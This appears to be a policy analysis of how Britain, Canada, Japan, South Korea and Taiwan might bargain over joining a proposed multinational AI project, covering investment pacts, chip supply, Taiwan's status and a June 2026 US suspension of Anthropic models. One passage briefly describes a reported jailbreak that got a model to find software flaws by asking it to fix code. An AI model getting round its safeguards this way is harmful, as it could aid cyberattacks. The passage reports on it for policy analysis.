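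A promise from the United States might not satisfy the UK, because Washington has already suspended one AI agreement between them. The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025. This informal memorandum covered joint AI research, common standards, exports of data centers and models, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Alongside it, companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment, most of it in AI infrastructure. Washington suspended the deal in December 2025. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks restarted the following February but had only partly revived the deal by late October, when the two governments still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules.

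The UK's digital services tax is the obvious thing for it to trade. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and raises about £800 million a year, largely from American companies. In August 2026, under threat of tariffs, the government signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). If the government gives up the tax merely to revive the 2025 memorandum, it won't be able to trade it for a seat in a joint project.

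Defence cooperation between the UK and the United States is going better. In September 2026 their defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). MacAskill includes the UK among his proposed founding members because the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share sensitive intelligence. The UK could also contribute researchers, though many already work for Google DeepMind.

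The UK's public spending on AI hardware is modest. The government's hardware plan is worth £1.1 billion, and the accompanying compute strategy includes a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026) reports these figures alongside private commitments of nearly £4 billion from the chip maker AMD and the cloud company Nebius. The government also has a £500 million Sovereign AI programme, and in November 2026 its Sovereign AI unit invested in Fractile, a British designer of AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). These sums may overlap, and even added together they would cover only about a sixth of an equal founder's share.

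The clearest attempt at a British model is Lumen Sovereign, from the London start-up Cosine. It is meant to let banks, defence companies and government departments use AI without sending sensitive data through foreign-controlled systems. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists eleven organisations that signed memoranda to help shape it, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems. Vodafone's business arm joined in July. The Sovereign AI programme backs the project, and the finished model should be able to run on networks with no outside connection, according to *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* (Mobile News).

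Cosine calls Lumen a frontier model, but the computer it plans to use makes this doubtful. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of peak, the machine would need almost fifteen years to reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations. In three months it could perform between 1 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which may be plenty for a secure assistant in a bank or a ministry. With so little computing power, Britain would give up almost nothing for now by accepting the treaty's limit on training, whereas the EU might give up more.

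In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then the British business secretary, suggested exploring a technology partnership with the EU like the one Britain has with the United States (Martuscelli 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). It is uncertain whether this would bring Britain much compute, but a British government that fears losing its privileged access in Washington has reason to pursue it.

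### Canada: electricity, Cohere and friends in Europe

At Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney argued that middle powers have to act together or great powers will decide for them. He wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so that Canada wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. At Évian, he told other leaders that Canada aimed to build "AI sovereignty", alongside online safety and opportunities for workers and businesses (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

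In October 2026 Carney's government committed up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments. According to *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), Cohere must keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030. Ottawa will pay in stages and check progress. Private investors in the same round include the American chip supplier Nvidia and the German retail group Schwarz. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that Cohere expects the round could reach 7 billion dollars.

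The stake comes on top of the C$2 billion Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which Ottawa announced in 2024. Up to C$1 billion of that was for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for commercial data centers and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies and researchers buy computing time. *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* (Sandle, 2026) gives the motive in its title. The June order had just shown Canadians that the closest neighbour of the United States could lose access like anyone else.

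Canada's federal commitments are large for a country of about 41 million people, but C$1.6 billion is well under a tenth of an equal founder's share in MacAskill's plan. Ottawa would have to make much of its contribution in kind, most obviously as electricity. Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, has about 37,000 megawatts of generating capacity, nearly all of it hydroelectric. But little of this is idle, and Quebec requires ministerial approval for any new connection of 5 megawatts or more. In 2025 Alberta's grid operator limited new connections for large data centers to 1,200 megawatts until 2028. Even that could power about 600,000 chips at roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling, which is as many as the EU requires across its seven gigafactories. The provinces control this electricity, so Carney could offer it to a joint project only if their premiers agreed.

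Canada would also contribute AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton did much of the research behind modern AI at Canadian universities, and Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton each have a national AI institute. The federal government founded an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. But many graduates leave for American companies, which is why the Cohere conditions include jobs and research partnerships in Canada.

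In a joint project, Carney would probably ask first for guaranteed access to the AI, which Canadians could keep using on computers in Canada. He would also want to protect Cohere, which Canada partly owns, because if the project hired only the largest American laboratories, Canada would be paying to strengthen Cohere's competitors. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the Évian summit that the G7 should aim to produce both the most capable AI in the world and the second most capable. This would leave room for several developers in democracies, whereas MacAskill wants a single project to have a near-monopoly on AGI.

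Canada has also spent the year reducing its reliance on Washington. In February it became the first non-European member of SAFE, an EU programme for buying defence equipment, and a Montreal company has since won an order to make radios for Poland. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) describes an AI alliance with Germany that Canada's AI minister promoted in September. Carney may still accept American leadership, as he reportedly did at Évian. He has no obvious way to fund a frontier model without it, and giving Washington a majority of the votes might do him less political damage at home than a deal that moved Cohere to the United States.

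The table lists what each government would probably ask for first and what it could most easily give in return. The entries are inferences from the governments' conduct so far.

| Party | Likely first demand | Likely concession |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A founding seat, with the AI Act applying to models sold in Europe | Accept the project's safety tests as proof of compliance |
| UK | A legal right to test every model before release | Cut or end the digital services tax |
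| Canada | Guaranteed access from Canadian data centers, and room for Cohere to keep developing models | Accept an American voting majority and offer electricity, if the provinces agree |

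## What do Japan, South Korea and Taiwan want?

Canada could offer a joint project electricity, and Europe could offer it a large market, but a frontier data center would still need parts from East Asia. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the processors. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each processor. Japanese companies supply much of the silicon, chemicals and machinery that all these factories use.

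Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American protection against their neighbours, chiefly China and North Korea. The United States has defence treaties with Japan, where it keeps about 55,000 troops, and South Korea, where it keeps about 28,500. It has no such treaty with Taiwan. American law has provided for arms sales to the island since 1979, but it doesn't oblige the United States to fight for it. European governments depend on American forces too, but they would still be allied with one another if the United States lost interest in NATO. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no comparable alliance to fall back on, so a quarrel with the United States over AI would be more dangerous for them.

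### Paying for projects that Washington picks

In 2025, in return for lower tariffs, Japan and South Korea both promised the United States far more money than MacAskill's plan would require from them. The *Memorandum of Understanding* of 4 September 2025 between Japan and the United States provides for 550 billion dollars of Japanese investment by 19 January 2029, the day before President Trump's term ends. The money is for American projects in fields such as chips, energy and AI.

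An American committee under the commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president chooses among them. Before recommending a project, the committee should consult a second committee, with members from both countries, about strategic and legal concerns. After the president chooses a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to pay. Japan may decline, but it then forgoes the interest due on its investments until the United States has gained the amount Japan withheld. The president may also put new tariffs on Japanese goods.

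The United States manages each investment through a separate company, and the formula for dividing the returns favours it. Suppose Japan funds a plant with a working life of 20 years by investing 10 billion dollars at 5% interest. In the first year Japan is due 1 billion, half of it interest and half repayment. The two governments share the plant's cash equally until each has received 1 billion, and then the United States takes 90% of the rest. If the plant generates 3 billion, Japan gets 1.1 billion before American taxes and the United States gets 1.9 billion. If it generates only 1 billion, Japan gets half of what it is due and has to wait for the remainder.

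South Korea pledged 350 billion dollars, with 150 billion for shipbuilding and 200 billion for other strategic investments, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025). The terms largely follow Japan's, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026), but Seoul feared that large outflows would weaken its currency and won a limit of 20 billion dollars a year. The American committee must also judge a project commercially reasonable before recommending it. The profit-sharing formula doesn't apply to the shipbuilding money, as the Korean industry minister explained in The Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025).

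The institute sees a moral hazard in this arrangement: American officials have a reason to pick risky projects, because the United States takes most of the gains from a success while Korea bears the loss from a failure. Korean companies also have no guaranteed role. One of the first Japanese-funded projects, a factory for industrial diamond grit, is led by Element Six, which is owned by De Beers, rather than by a Japanese company.

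South Korea set up a state company in June 2026 to manage its pledge to invest 350 billion dollars in the United States (CNA, *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge*, 2026). By September, the two governments' disagreements about ownership and cost increases had stalled the first project (Nam, *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms*, 2026), but they announced it at the end of that month. The project is a 22.3 billion dollar gas-fired power station in Encinal, Texas, with a capacity of 6,472 megawatts (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Fact Sheet* on the Korean investments, 2026). Two American companies will operate it. At two kilowatts per chip, it could power more than three million AI chips in American data centers.

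Investing in the United States has done little to relieve the trade pressure on South Korea. Korea had just transferred its first 2.4 billion dollars when *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reported that Trump had threatened to double tariffs unless Korea also joined a 54-billion-dollar gas project in Alaska. Washington had already imposed a 12.5% tariff on many Korean goods over forced labour in supply chains. A further investigation, into industrial overcapacity in 16 economies, could push the total tariff above the 15% that Korea thought it had secured.

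In October 2026, Japan and the United States agreed on the first chip project under Japan's investment pledge, a factory in New York State. The project will cost about 10 billion dollars and might grow to 21 billion, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *対米投資で初の半導体案件、NY州に約100億ドル 年内着工、最大210億ドルへ拡大も*.

Japan and South Korea signed these memoranda to protect their car exports, not to gain a say over American industry, and the memoranda are not joint projects. Still, the sums are large enough that money need not keep either country out of a joint project. Japan's pledge is about 29 times an equal founder's share under MacAskill's plan, and Korea's annual limit alone is slightly more than one share. But much of the money is lending that both governments hope to recover, so they could not simply redirect it to buying equity in a risky venture.

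The memoranda also suggest that Tokyo and Seoul would probably ask for a ceiling on each year's payments and the right to refuse the next training run without facing a tariff. Under MacAskill's proposal, members would receive profits in proportion to what they invest, which is a much better bargain for them than a tenth of the surplus. But Washington might see little point in offering it. American officials can already choose the projects, run the companies and keep 90% of the surplus, so they would give up a lot by sharing votes as well as more of the profits.

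### Their own models

At home, Japan and South Korea spend a small fraction of these amounts on AI models. At the end of 2025, the Japanese government planned to put about 1 trillion yen (roughly $6 billion) into domestic AI over five years. The government's main venture is Noetra, which a state technology agency selected to develop models for robots and other machines. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, including the bank MUFG, and that Sony, SoftBank, NEC, Honda and the AI company Preferred Networks are taking part in its research.

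Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even at the speed of the older Blackwell chips, this cluster could reach the training limit in MacAskill's treaty in about fourteen months, and Rubin chips are faster. Japan would therefore make a real but small sacrifice by accepting the limit, since Noetra wants models that are useful in Japanese factories, hospitals and power grids, and is not trying to build the most capable general model.

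South Korea has organised its programme as a contest to build Korean models that come close to the best foreign ones. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, with a planned budget of about 530 billion won, or less than 400 million dollars. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had reused part of a Chinese model, which counted against it because the contest was meant to produce independent technology. The ministry later added a start-up, Motif Technologies.

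The results are respectable for the money. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models, according to ministry figures that Brookings cites. In 2025 South Korea produced eight such models, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. This count doesn't measure quality, and Brookings judges that the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese systems.

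Korea could become more ambitious. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and four Korean companies. If those chips ever ran as a single Blackwell cluster, they could reach the treaty's limit in about six weeks. But like Noetra's chips, they come from an American company under American export rules. Both governments would therefore probably place a high value on the right to buy frontier chips, one of MacAskill's membership benefits.

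They would also want to keep their industrial data at home. Brookings points out that Japanese manufacturers hold decades of factory-floor data, which they could use to improve a shared model without handing the data over. They could do this through federated training, in which each factory trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. A project that offered only a central API in Virginia would be much less attractive to Toyota or Samsung than one that let them adapt a model on their own premises.

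### Taiwan's silicon shield

Taiwan has less interest in building a frontier model than in remaining indispensable to those who do. Taiwanese companies produce over 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. Many Taiwanese believe that their chip factories help protect them from China, an idea known as the silicon shield. Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real* describes two ways this could work. China might hold back because an invasion would endanger its own chip supply, and the United States and others might defend the island to protect theirs.

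A separate Council on Foreign Relations article disputes the first half of the shield argument, that Taiwan's chip industry deters China from attacking. China's wish to control Taiwan is older than the chip industry, and the article argues that it would be just as strong if the island were poor and agrarian. A government that decides on war will already have accepted the economic cost. The article seems right about Beijing's goal, though a high cost could still affect when it acts. Its argument doesn't affect the second half, which depends on whether Americans would fight.

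The shield also depends on the Netherlands, because TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML (Pham and Scholten, 2026, *The Chain of Peace*). An army that captured TSMC's factories would gain very little if ASML stopped supporting them.

The United States wants to depend less on Taiwan. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has set a goal of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reported that Trump has claimed the country could take half of the world chip market. Some American commentators, including Goldstein (2026) in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, see dependence itself as the danger.

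In July 2026, TSMC added 100 billion dollars to its planned American investment, bringing the total to 265 billion, according to *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* (Chuang, 2026). *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reported that the Taiwanese cabinet responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan. Earlier that month, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, predicted that American capacity was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity at home. He has an interest in saying so, but the Stimson Center, an American research institute, also expects American factories to supplement Taiwanese production, because demand is growing faster than new plants can meet it.

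Whether TSMC's factories in Arizona weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" depends on how much of the company's most advanced production stays in Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that joint investment could strengthen the shield by tying American companies more closely to Taiwanese ones. A joint project that ordered millions of chips would also strengthen it, as long as Taiwan made them. Taipei therefore has some reason to welcome such a project even without a seat, and a strong reason to resist any clause that moves the most advanced production elsewhere.

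### What Taiwan agreed to in 2026

In January 2026 Taiwan and the United States made an agreement that rewards Taiwanese companies for moving production to the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* on the agreement, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI. The Taiwanese government will provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. In return, the United States limits its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%.

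Future chip tariffs will depend on what a company builds in America. While building a factory there, a company may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of these tariffs, and up to 1.5 times once it is complete. For a plant designed to make 100,000 wafers a month, the company could import 250,000 a month from Taiwan free of them during construction and 150,000 afterwards. Because the allowance shrinks when a factory is finished, TSMC has a reason to keep building.

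The $250 billion figure overstates the new investment because it includes $100 billion that TSMC had already committed, according to The Standard's *US Taiwan finalize deal to cut tariffs boost purchases of US goods*. But Taiwan, unlike Japan and South Korea, kept an arrangement in which its companies invest for themselves and own what they build.

| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
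| Pledge | $550 billion | $350 billion, with a limit of $20 billion a year | $250 billion from companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees |
| Who chooses the projects | The US president | The US president; shipbuilding needs US approval | The investing companies |
| Who runs them | Companies under US management | Companies under US management, except in shipbuilding | The Taiwanese investors |
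| Who gets the surplus | 90% US, 10% Japan | 90% US, 10% Korea, except in shipbuilding | The investors |

Taiwan probably got better terms partly because Washington couldn't run an advanced chip factory without TSMC's engineers, whereas it could use Japanese money without Japanese managers. The agreement didn't end the uncertainty, because Taiwan is among the 16 economies in the American overcapacity investigation. In late November 2026, its government was still expressing confidence about the outcome, according to *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心* (應, 2026).

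It has not settled the question of protection either. Trump was holding back $11 billion in arms for Taiwan when he met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev 2026), a commentator's newsletter.

### Can a project exclude the maker of its chips?

MacAskill would make Japan and South Korea founding members because the chip industry needs them, but by that test Taiwan should come first. He leaves Taiwan out because he hopes China will join later. Under his draft treaty for Forethought, Taiwan could also join later, under the name "Chinese Taipei".

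The project would not need Taiwan as a member just to buy chips. Nvidia buys from TSMC without giving Taipei a vote, and Washington obtained the January agreement without offering Taiwan any say over AI. TSMC needs American customers, software and machines, so the Taiwanese government would hurt its own economy if it banned chip sales to the project.

But MacAskill hopes for more than an ordinary supply contract, including new TSMC plants and perhaps exclusive access to the newest chips. Countries outside the project would have to promise not to supply those that break its rules. Taiwan's government would have to enforce such promises through export licences and find land, water and electricity for the new plants. It is hard to see why it would do all this for a project that accepted Germany as a founder but not Taiwan.

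Taipei would be more alarmed by China's place in the plan than by its own absence from it. Member countries may buy frontier chips and influence the project's decisions, so if China joined, it would gain the right to buy the kind of chip that the United States has spent years restricting. Many of those chips would come from Taiwan. The treaty would also promise countries in good standing that members wouldn't use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. None of the nine founders formally recognises Taiwan as a state, so Taipei couldn't be sure that the promise covered it. Beijing could even argue that the promise protected its claim to the island.

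Taiwanese leaders would see all this alongside Lutnick's 40% goal and the delayed arms, and would probably conclude that Washington wanted the chips and was prepared to bargain with Beijing over Taiwan. An embargo would still be unlikely, since Taiwan needs American support. It would more likely keep the newest production processes at home, delay approvals for TSMC's expansion abroad and demand more in return for every new commitment. The project would still get chips, but perhaps not the guaranteed and growing supply that is one of MacAskill's main reasons for inviting allies.

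In exchange, the founders would get a somewhat better chance of Chinese membership, which looks unlikely to begin with. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and China would need permission to train large models of its own. In July 2026, China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members.

Another reason to doubt that Taiwan's presence would keep China out is that the two already belong to several of the same international organizations. Taiwan was a founding member of the Asian Development Bank in 1966. When China joined twenty years later, Taiwan kept its shares and votes, but the bank began listing Taiwan as "Taipei,China". Taiwan stayed away from two annual meetings, then returned under protest. China and Taiwan also both belong to the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and to the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan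 three weeks after China.

These precedents don't prove that Beijing would accept the same arrangement for AI. In 1986 China was poor and wanted the bank's loans. It is much stronger now, and Taiwan would have a founder's rights. Taiwan's fragment of the encrypted weights would be only a modest security risk, because decryption would require two-thirds of the founders, or seven of the ten if Taiwan joined. Beijing would object mainly to the status that comes with being a founder. Still, the bank's history suggests that the founders could include Taiwan from the start, under a name Beijing has tolerated elsewhere, and negotiate with China later.

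### A seat for a government that few others recognise

China's seat at the United Nations passed from Taipei to Beijing in 1971, and only about a dozen governments now have full diplomatic relations with Taiwan. A founding treaty that listed Taiwan as a state would force every other signatory to change its China policy, and China could impose serious penalties in response. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in 2021 with "Taiwanese" instead of "Taipei" in its name, China blocked imports from Lithuania and pressured companies that used Lithuanian parts.

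Washington and Taipei have no formal diplomatic relations, so they sign agreements through unofficial offices that do the work of embassies, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. When the two offices signed a further trade agreement in February 2026, they defined Taiwan's side as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", the name Taiwan uses in the World Trade Organization (WTO). This name works because the WTO is open to any territory that runs its own trade policy, whether or not others call it a state.

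A joint project could write a similar rule into its charter. MacAskill comes close, since he invites "economic areas" as well as countries to become ordinary members. A country that contributed more than 1% of the investment would also get a board seat, which would cost Taiwan just over $10 billion in a trillion-dollar project. But he reserves votes and board seats for countries without defining the word, so Taiwan would have to settle whether it qualifies before paying, or it might get only a claim on the profits.

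The draft's rule on refusing applicants would help Taiwan. Refusing a willing applicant is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Even if China bought all the equity open to later members (23% of the total), it couldn't keep Taiwan out by itself.

If Taiwan could not get a seat, TSMC might buy shares instead, since MacAskill would admit companies worth more than a trillion dollars. This would avoid the diplomatic problem almost entirely, but it would do little for the Taiwanese government, because companies would get profits but no votes and the government owns only about 6% of TSMC. If TSMC held 2% of the project, the government's indirect stake would be about 0.12%. Foreign investors own most of the rest of TSMC. Its managers also have duties to these investors, who might prefer a profitable factory in Arizona to stronger protection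 for Taiwan.

A separate contract between the project and Taiwan, signed through the two unofficial offices, would probably be worth more than a small shareholding. Taipei could promise chips in return for reliable access to the models, a commitment to leave the most advanced production on the island, and limits on what the project sold to China. It would have no vote, but unlike a small shareholder, it could withhold chips if the project broke the terms.

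Taiwan might also attend meetings as an observer, as it did at the launch of Pax Silica, where it took part without signing the declaration. An observer would at least hear about a planned model or a Chinese application before the decision. But others could revoke that status. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 and lost its invitation after it elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. Taipei would therefore want its observer status written into the project's founding agreement, so that it didn't need a new invitation each year.

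## How well founded is the fear of being cut off?

Taipei's wish for a written guarantee reflects a fear that most allies of a stronger power share. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder called it the fear of abandonment in a 1984 article, *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. An ally abandons its partners if it changes sides, or if it keeps the treaty but fails to help when they expect it to. Snyder also described the fear of entrapment, in which an ally drags its partners into a conflict over interests they share only partly or not at all.

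Easing the fear of abandonment usually worsens the fear of entrapment, and vice versa. A government that fears abandonment can promise more and back its ally in every quarrel, but the ally may then take more risks and draw it into a conflict. Keeping its distance reduces that danger but gives the ally less reason to come to its aid. Western European leaders faced both problems around 1980. Many doubted that an American president would risk American cities to defend theirs. New American missiles in Europe eased that doubt, but they also persuaded many European voters that the superpowers might fight a nuclear war on their soil.

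Snyder expected a state to fear abandonment most when it needed the alliance more than its partner did and the partner's promises were vague. The allies depend on American AI models and have no promise of access at all. A partner's past conduct also matters, and in 1946 Congress ended atomic cooperation with Britain despite wartime agreements.

An ally risks entrapment through what it does to keep its access to AI. The Netherlands could prove its loyalty by adopting every American restriction on selling chip-making machines to China, but ASML would lose sales and China might retaliate. If the Dutch stayed out of such disputes, Washington might trust them less with its newest models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* compares access to American AI with the nuclear umbrella, since both may have downsides for those who depend on them. It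 adds that European governments and critical infrastructure do not yet rely much on the leading American models, so a cut-off would do limited damage for now.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Both have the same underlying abilities, including exceptional skill at finding software flaws. Anthropic put Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse, on general release but gave Mythos only to selected organisations. A week earlier, President Trump had signed the executive order behind the voluntary review of frontier models, which allows up to a month of vetting before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

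At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the two models for everyone, including Americans, and kept its other models running.

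The official reason was national security, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently helped trigger the order.

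The legal basis was odd. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China. The order nevertheless applied to anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, so it restricted British hospitals as well as Russian intelligence agencies.

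By 26 June the administration had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*.

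In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities examine its frontier models for weaknesses before release. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove mentions no role for allied governments in these terms.

The interruption did little direct damage, since the models were three days old and few customers could have come to rely on them. But frontier models are replaced quickly. Mythos 5 had a successor by 25 September at the latest, so the 18-day interruption took up at least a sixth of its time as the newest version. That could matter to a bank trying to find security flaws in its software before attackers do.

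### What allies heard from Washington

The allies seem to have learned of the order when the public did. Britain had more reason than most to expect a warning, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The British government spent the following days asking for an exemption. By 16 June, a Telegraph source cited in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) put the chance of special treatment for Britain at zero. American officials indicated that if they relaxed the order, they would probably do so for everyone at once.

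Another official explained the refusal to the New York Post, saying that exempting an ally would be "completely illogical" because the purpose was to protect American technology, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026). This doesn't fit easily with the stated concern about a jailbreak. If the danger was that anyone could trick Fable into helping with cyberattacks, American and foreign criminals alike could do so, and vetted allied agencies posed little risk.

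Several delegations raised the "trusted partners" idea with American officials, mainly Lutnick, at the opening dinner of the Évian summit. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that it would have exempted only a limited number of partners from the ban. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* objects that such a scheme would divide the West by giving some allies broad access and others little or none.

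The summit produced no agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. President Macron said he expected progress on wider access within weeks, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The ban ended 13 days later, but it is hard to tell whether the allies had much to do with it. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had also called for its end in an open letter, and Anthropic had added safeguards against the jailbreak, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

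### Who gets Mythos

When Washington lifted the order, the allies got Fable back, but most of them had never had Mythos. In mid-June no European bank had access to it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had negotiated access with Anthropic early that month, and the ban on foreign nationals followed within days. The British institute, however, had been using Mythos since April, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* says that in earlier work with Anthropic, government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information.

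The dispute was still open when the allies met for the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, explains why they cared so much. In an American government test, Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours, and an adversary with a similar model might find weaknesses in an ally's networks just as quickly. Washington had moved from a ban to wider allied access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations. European governments still wanted more access, and some were building their own AI for defence. But the issue was expected to barely come up in the summit's official business.

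Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI also needed the US government's approval for the lists of partners that received their most capable cyber models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but two people familiar with it disputed that. So an ally could no longer get access by persuading Anthropic alone, as ENISA had tried to do.

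In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and, for the first time, left the British institute out of its pre-release tests. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had made the administration's request to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Practice had been less consistent, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month.

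The administration reportedly reversed this request in October. According to The Straits Times, American developers may share their models early with the British without getting into trouble with the White House, but they don't have to. Other allies have even less assurance. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said in mid-October that it was unclear whether the administration's still unpublished testing framework forbids sharing models with foreign governments.

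The diplomats at Évian had wanted Washington to grant its allies an exemption, but the "trusted partner" label now applies to companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a White House programme that gives companies access to the most advanced models before their public release, under rules that outsiders struggle to understand. No version for allied governments appears to have followed by early December 2026.

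### Collateral damage or a weapon?

Two explanations of the June order appeared within days, with different implications for allies. Leicht (2026) argued in *The Moonshot* that the administration wanted to stop Fable for domestic cybersecurity reasons and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. On his account, nobody in Washington seriously considered the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage". Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, saw the start of an era in which the United States uses its AI as a weapon against traditional allies. *‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him as saying that the other G7 members were upset that non-American users were treated differently.

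If Renda is right, an ally can probably regain access by giving Washington something it wants, though it may then face another demand. On Leicht's account, the ally has nothing to concede and good behaviour won't protect it.

Most of what happened in June supports Leicht. There is no public sign that Washington asked the allies for anything in exchange for the models, though it openly makes such demands on other issues. Human Events reported that, as the Évian summit opened, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless Macron ended France's digital services tax. The AI order came with no such condition, and the department lifted it for all countries at once.

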